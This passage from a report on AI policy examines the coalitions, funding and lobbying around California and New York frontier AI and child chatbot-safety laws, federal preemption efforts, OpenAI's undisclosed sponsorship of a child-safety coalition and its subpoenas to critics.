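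CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They objected that the bill covered developers by size, arguing that small companies could build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's expert panel had made the same point, so the criticism was reasonable. But it was awkward for groups that speak for small business, because a law without a size threshold would have reached more small developers. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the bill for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens." A minority chamber of commerce making the compliance-cost argument would have been closer to Anthropic's position than to CalChamber's.

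The industry won large concessions without any such ally. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate had passed the earlier version 37 to 0, and the Assembly passed the amended one 45 to 7.

### The RAISE Act and the universities

New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 53 but was stricter in places. The version the legislature passed required developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. NetChoice (2025) asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. It warned of contradictory state laws and compared developers to carmakers, who it said are not blamed when drivers speed.

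The other prominent opponent was the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and universities. It wrote to the legislature's leaders on June 10 "as representatives of the open source AI community," including academic experts and nonprofits (AI Alliance, 2025). It argued that the bill would effectively keep the most advanced open models out of New York, because it made developers responsible for uses they could not control. In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the AI Alliance also ran advertisements on Meta's platforms. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and their possible audience at more than two million people.

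The Alliance's members include Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and Uber. The Verge reported that they also include New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth, Northeastern and Notre Dame. The universities played a role something like that of civil-rights organizations in telephone companies' campaigns, since a legislator who discounts Meta's opinion of an AI law may still respect Cornell's. But membership is a weak form of endorsement. Organizations that signed MMTC's filings had at least agreed to them, while a university may have joined the Alliance for research reasons and never considered the RAISE Act. Its faculty may also have disagreed among themselves, as researchers did over SB 1047.

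On the other side, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes, in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published on December 12. Some wrote that they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. Hochul signed a weakened version that month. The Alliance's letter and advertisements were a small part of what the parents called an "aggressive lobbying campaign" by the largest AI companies, so the universities' names may have made little difference.

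| Bill | Supporters from outside AI safety and technology | Opponents from outside the technology industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Latino Community Foundation, SEIU California | Small and disabled veteran businesses, women business owners, some university researchers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Unions, children's advocates, University of California | Los Angeles County Business Federation, CalChamber (unless amended) | Signed in 2025 after amendments |
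| RAISE Act, New York | More than 150 parents | Universities, as members of the AI Alliance | Signed in weakened form in December 2025 |

### From an executive order to a federal floor

Within months of the Senate vote, the industry and the White House tried again to override state AI laws. On November 26, 2025, Representative Matsui (2025) of California argued in writing against both a new moratorium and a planned executive order, and cited SB 53 as an example of what states could do. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

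Several civil-rights leaders, including Al Sharpton of the National Action Network, responded jointly in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference, said that automated systems had wrongly kept people from housing, health care and jobs, and that her organization could "never support a ban on local protections" while no federal safeguards existed. A federal law with strong protections against discrimination might meet that condition, even if it ended the states' power over frontier models.

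Colorado, whose act had become the main target, backed down before any court ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

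The main proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported. A safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Leadership Conference objected that it left out civil rights. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the federation's technology center, said the omission would expose people to wrongful imprisonment and to discrimination in jobs, housing, education and health care, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

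More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed an open letter against the draft. Two weeks after the draft's release, over 130 groups, including SEIU, Common Cause and an environmental organization, asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Randi Weingarten, president of a teachers' union, and Sara Nelson, president of a flight attendants' union, gave the draft a "hard no."

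Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the bill. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would leave in place generally applicable law, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, and protections for minors. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, called it a targeted alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by Obernolte's office.

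On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective ones in place. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The bill will expire with this Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Federal proposal | Effect on algorithmic-discrimination law | Effect on frontier AI safety law |
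|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | States could not enforce it, or would lose broadband money under the Senate's version | The same |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money if "onerous" | The same |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | Blocked for three years where it regulates AI developers | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly preserved | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |
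| Revised outline, November 2026 | Mostly preserved | Stronger state laws survive |

The industry still wants one national rule. CCIA estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the association's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them, about 12 percent. It also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act.

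### What the civil-rights groups were defending

Until July 2026, civil-rights organizations could oppose a federal ban on state AI laws without taking a position on frontier AI safety laws. Defending Colorado's act or a state's facial recognition rules meant opposing the whole ban, which also protected SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban preserved the states' power to pass both kinds of law, although most of the organizations that had asked for that outcome never took a public position on SB 1047 or SB 53.

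The groups' own accounts of their priorities are consistent with this. In September 2025 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) asked a House subcommittee for federal AI policy that included independent audits and limits on the collection of personal data. Frontier bills have also included audits, but to check for catastrophic risks. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), published by the organization's technology center, contains seven essays on hiring, disability, data center placement, immigration surveillance, Latino civil rights, state law and voting. The leaders of LULAC and Asian Americans Advancing Justice each wrote one, and none of the seven is about catastrophic risk.

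The clearest exception is the ACLU, which listed "AI safety laws" beside privacy and antidiscrimination rules when it attacked the June draft. It cited them as laws that states would lose and did not argue for any particular frontier law. SEIU, a labor union, and the two advocacy arms of the Economic Security Project, an economic-policy group, went further and worked for frontier bills in California, which is more than any large civil-rights membership organization has done.

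The groups' silence on frontier AI laws does not come from hostility to them. A model that helped someone release a disease would hurt their members along with everyone else, but a small policy staff has to choose which issues to work on. Some of the groups might also support frontier laws if a bill's sponsors asked them to, but nobody has published a record of which groups were asked.

The FRONTIER Act separated the two causes by leaving most discrimination law to the states. The Leadership Conference and the ACLU had objected in June to the broader draft. Less than two weeks after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower bill, Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reported for a Black newspaper in Washington that civil-rights advocates feared federal policy would take away states' ability to regulate discriminatory AI. The Federal Trade Commission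 had proposed on July 1 to declare that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, and EPIC had told the agency that it lacked the power to do so.

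## Coalitions funded by AI companies and by their opponents

The best-documented coalition that an AI company has built is the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee focused on children's use of chatbots that OpenAI set up in January 2026. It recruited child-safety groups without telling all of them who was paying for it. Supporters of AI regulation also have wealthy backers, and in 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to find out whether its rivals were among them.

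### Two ballot measures become one

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social relationships, if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual talk. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, had sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

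Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions, and in December OpenAI proposed a competing one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed, and critics said the measure was meant to block stronger protections. Under both texts, the measure with more yes votes would have canceled the other.

On January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. In return, Common Sense dropped a ban on smartphones in schools and a rule against minors using chatbots capable of sexual conversation. It also dropped a provision of its original measure, described in MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, that would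 have given harmed children a right to sue.

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense, called the measure it negotiated with OpenAI the strongest of its kind in the country and said that competing measures would have confused voters (Common Sense Media, 2026). Like the Latino groups that negotiated with Comcast in 2010, Common Sense took advantage of a company's need for its goodwill. But Comcast had offered jobs and television channels in exchange for support on a separate question, while OpenAI and Common Sense bargained over the rules themselves.

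Some of Common Sense's allies objected that it had bargained alone. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said Steyer had left out the advocates who had been working with him on legislation, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

### OpenAI's name in the state filing and in the emails

OpenAI's lawyers formed the committee on January 8, the day before the announcement. The company pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. The San Francisco Standard revealed on April 1 that OpenAI was the committee's only funder and that some members had not known this. Zukas (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands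 to Profit*, a post on the blog of a company that sells privacy software.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What a reader would learn about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Joint announcement | It supports a measure that Common Sense wrote |
| January 22 | Filing with the state | It sponsors the committee |
| February | Emails to child-safety groups | Nothing in the text, which called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense"; OpenAI's name was in the fine print of an attached flyer |
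| March | Emails asking groups to endorse principles | Nothing |
| From March 17 | Coalition's homepage and membership page | Nothing |

OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), the January filing, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety." Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, signed it. A group that looked up the committee would have immediately found its connection to OpenAI, and the press had covered the January agreement widely.

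OpenAI's funding would still have been easy to miss. The February emails were accurate about Common Sense but didn't mention the company that was paying. The law required the flyer's fine print, probably because the flyer promoted a ballot measure. By March the committee's consultants were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety," which no ballot law covers. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a local television report that described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the two were separate.

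The coalition listed fourteen organizations when it launched publicly. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading." Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering who was behind it. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin told the Standard he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules. The emails also named state legislators' offices as collaborators, but the offices told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

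OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. In an August letter to Newsom, it claimed "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" but did not mention the coalition.

Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing." "Front group" is more exact, because the member organizations were real, unlike the people behind the fake net neutrality comments. But OpenAI had created the coalition that spoke for them, and the coalition's website presented it as independent. The main argument against calling it a front group is that its state filing disclosed its sponsor, which a true front would have hidden.

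Gizmodo and Zukas also suggested a private motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs World, a company that sells age verification. Under the measure, a chatbot company could have estimated ages with its own technology or used a signal from the phone's operating system, so it would not have needed to buy World's product. There is no evidence that this interest shaped the measure.

### Protection for children or protection from lawsuits

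In early February, the leaders of eight technology-accountability and child-safety organizations told legislators that the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would exempt AI companies from basic consumer protections. The Sacramento law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk (2026) had submitted the measure. The leaders' letter, published by Common Cause (2026), goes through the measure point by point, and the measure's text supports most of the letter's criticisms of enforcement.

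The measure's risk assessments and parental alerts depended on a definition of "severe harm" that covered only serious physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Depression or terror that a chatbot caused in a child would not have counted. Other provisions, including those on content that encourages eating disorders and on simulated sexual relationships, did not depend on this definition.

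The larger change was in who could enforce the rules.

| Proposal | Could a harmed child sue under it? | Penalties or damages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense's first measure | Yes | $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, or triple the actual damages if greater |
| Merged measure, January 2026 | No, only the attorney general could enforce the new rules | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful |
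| SB 1119, July 2026 version | Yes | Up to $5,000 per violation, or $15,000 if intentional, in suits by public prosecutors; actual and punitive damages in suits by families |

Suppose that a company broke the rules 200 times with the same child, without doing so willfully. The child could have claimed the maximum fixed damages under the first measure, while the merged one allowed only a fifth as much, in penalties that the child's family could not seek:

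200 × 5,000 = $1,000,000

200 × 1,000 = $200,000

The merged measure would have preserved the right to sue under California's 2025 chatbot law and let a child or parent seek damages for actual harm under other state laws, as the parents of Adam Raine did. Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents accuse ChatGPT of having coached him. But the clause protected only people "acting in an individual capacity," so a company could have argued that voters had ruled out class actions. Another clause barred anyone from basing a claim under the state's unfair-competition law on a violation of the new rules. Both clauses would have mattered to a company that expected many suits.

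The letter overstated some other points. It claimed that a company would have to alert parents only if it was certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the measure required an alert when there was "a material risk." It also argued that OpenAI was probably exempt from the measure's privacy rules as a nonprofit, although OpenAI had restructured its business as a for-profit corporation months earlier.

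Critics also disliked how hard the measure would be to change. Amendments would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house and would have had to further the measure's purposes. Bennett thought this was OpenAI's reason for making the deal. The threshold was lower than the seven-eighths in Proposition 22, but an ordinary law needs only a majority, and chatbots were changing quickly.

Common Sense repeated that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer these objections one by one. Its claim described the measure's duties fairly, since they went well beyond the 2025 law, but not its remedies, which were weaker than those Common Sense had first proposed.

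OpenAI had a lot at stake. In March 2026, EPIC (2026) and other groups counted at least seven families that had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, and wrote that a company with such a record "does not get to write the rules." *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October, and that private plaintiffs filed a proposed class action the same week. A California measure would not have stopped suits under other states' laws, but its supporters had promoted it as a model for the rest of the country.

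### From the ballot to SB 1119

OpenAI had dropped the ballot campaign by February 12, when Encode and Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision and promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure. The committee stayed open and turned to the legislature, so its consultants were still recruiting groups in March.

Legislators used the measure but rewrote its enforcement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill built on the initiative's framework of age checks, risk assessments and audits. The July version also counted severe psychological harm. At least four of the organizations behind February's letter supported the bill, including Bennett's. CalChamber and other trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The American Innovators Network used the compliance-cost argument, saying the bill would cost startups disproportionately.

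The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The final text let families sue over violations involving crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) had urged him to sign in a letter that listed the provisions the company supported and did not mention the families' right to sue. The letter praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory," meaning a chatbot's ability to draw on earlier conversations. The July version would have turned that ability off for children unless a parent agreed. OpenAI may have come to accept liability to families, or it may have seen that a bill with almost no opposition would pass without its support.

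### Meta and the Digital Childhood Alliance

Meta is in a dispute with Apple and Google over who must check children's ages, and wants the two companies to do it through their app stores. In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws of that kind, with support from Meta, Snap and X, according to Pluribus News' *Google, Meta back California's Digital Age Assurance Act*.

The Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups, campaigned for these laws and wrote the model bill behind them. In July 2025, three people familiar with the funding told Bloomberg's Emily Birnbaum that Meta was helping to fund the Alliance, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*. Nobody has published the amount or shown that Meta founded the Alliance or chose its positions. On this evidence, the Alliance is a coalition with an undisclosed corporate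 donor, and calling it a front group would require proof that Meta controlled it.

An opinion article in Deseret News (2025) attacked the arrangement, arguing that Meta's competitors would have to build and pay for the age checks while Meta faced no consequences for the content and algorithms that harm children. Some advocates, however, sincerely prefer checks at the app store. Dina Alexander of Educate and Empower Kids asked why Apple and Google, which can track every purchase and login, could not help parents control what their children install. In *Apple and Google's Age Signals are a HUGE Win for Child Online*, Alexander saw the companies' new age tools as proof that app stores could do it. A single check at the app store is also simpler for parents than a separate one in every app.

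The two positions are compatible, since a state can require app stores to check ages and also hold Meta responsible for its own products. The Alliance's bill dealt only with the stores, so Meta gained from it regardless of its members' motives.

### Newly formed coalitions and established groups

AT&T sought support for its merger from civil-rights organizations that had existed for decades. They knew that AT&T was asking, and most knew that it had given them money, but the FCC and the public often did not know about the grants. In OpenAI's coalition, the groups themselves did not know who the sponsor was. Nothing suggests that OpenAI paid the fourteen members, who seem to have joined because they agreed with the principles in the emails. At least two no longer wanted to be associated with those principles once they learned who the sponsor was.

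A new coalition also has no reputation of its own, so it must rely on its members' reputations. An official who hears from the NAACP can ask its branches what they think, as reporters did during the Proposition 22 campaign, but a coalition formed two months earlier gives the official only a list of members, some of which may have misunderstood what they joined.

Child-safety groups were more willing than the older civil-rights organizations to reject a company's support. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that Fairplay had long wanted. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI's Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) welcomed the momentum, but Golin added that the endorsement did nothing to reduce the threat OpenAI's own products posed to children. A group that mainly criticizes technology companies loses more by appearing beside one than a group that mainly works on jobs or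 schooling.

### Grants to community groups and paid messengers

In July 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plan to restructure, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. Nonprofits had been among the plan's loudest critics. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October, after OpenAI agreed to place roughly a quarter of its assets in a nonprofit. The pending review gave OpenAI a reason to seek goodwill, but the first grants came in December, after the decision, and no recipient is known to have endorsed the restructuring in return.

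The OpenAI Foundation, which makes such grants, is not very separate from the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, reports that only two of the foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. Bertrand and colleagues studied whether groups that received grants from other corporate foundations later commented on rules that mattered to the donor company. The overlap between the boards makes it reasonable to ask the same about the OpenAI Foundation's grants, but it is too early for an answer.

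In November 2026, OpenAI publicly committed $2 million to research on AI and children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). Researchers who accept the money can disclose it in their publications, whereas the coalition's members could not disclose the coalition's funding because they did not know about it.

There is no public evidence that an AI developer or AI-industry political committee has paid a civil-rights organization or minority business group to take a position on AI law, though chambers of commerce don't have to name their sponsors. Google, which builds frontier models, has long funded such groups, but reporters have linked that money to fights over other issues.

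The industry's political groups have instead paid individuals. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, hired marketing agencies that offered influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI, according to a WIRED investigation described in the newsletter Obsolete. The agencies also approached the reporter who then exposed the campaign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI says he did so in a personal capacity and that the company has given neither group any money. Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied that it was one.

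### Money on the side of regulation

OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of AI executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and politically active nonprofits before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic gave mainly to groups that support regulation. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which backs AI safeguards. Anthropic would have to follow the laws it supports, but it can afford to, and it already does much of what SB 53 requires. A smaller competitor might see Anthropic's support for regulation as self-interested, just as critics saw OpenAI's support for the children's measure.

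Philanthropists pay for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. His investment is a potential conflict of interest, which groups that take the money should disclose to legislators. It does not show that Anthropic directs them, and Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

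Other backers of regulation have also formed coalitions. The Pro-Human AI Coalition says it unites more than 50 organizations. Its website lists co-founders including the billionaire Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Wealthy backers helped create this coalition, much as OpenAI created its own, but an organization invited to join could see the backers' names on the site's first page. The list of founders does not show how much each has given.

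Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the super PAC of that name, which started in June 2026, had about $5 million from technology workers, labor unions and parents. Democratic political operatives run it, so it is not a spontaneous movement of parents. Leading the Future had more than twenty times as much money at the time.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, the Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and other small groups that had criticized its restructuring. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was suing the company over the restructuring. OpenAI suspected that he or Meta was secretly paying its critics.

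OpenAI executive O'Leary, who later signed the coalition's state filing, said the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders. She wanted to know whether those funders owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, so OpenAI had to preserve evidence about it. He said using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, the frontier AI bill Encode was sponsoring.

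Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than it fits the Midas Project. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, received two 15-page subpoenas, one for the group and one for himself. They demanded the names of all its donors, with dates and amounts, whether or not they had any link to Musk, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They also sought its communications with journalists and lawmakers. A list of every donor goes well beyond what OpenAI would need to test a theory about Musk.

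Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, denied that her group was working for a competitor. According to Gizmodo, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Meta did not exist. Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and had criticized his AI company too.

Reporters found no evidence of payments from Musk or Meta to Encode or the Midas Project. OpenAI had inferred a connection to Musk because the head of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners, an elderly couple, said they had named it after the street, which was once called Tesla Street.

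It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funds its critics. Reporters had asked MMTC the same question, and the public could reasonably ask it of the children's coalition a few months later. But answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small nonprofit, even one with nothing to hide. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project after reading about the case.
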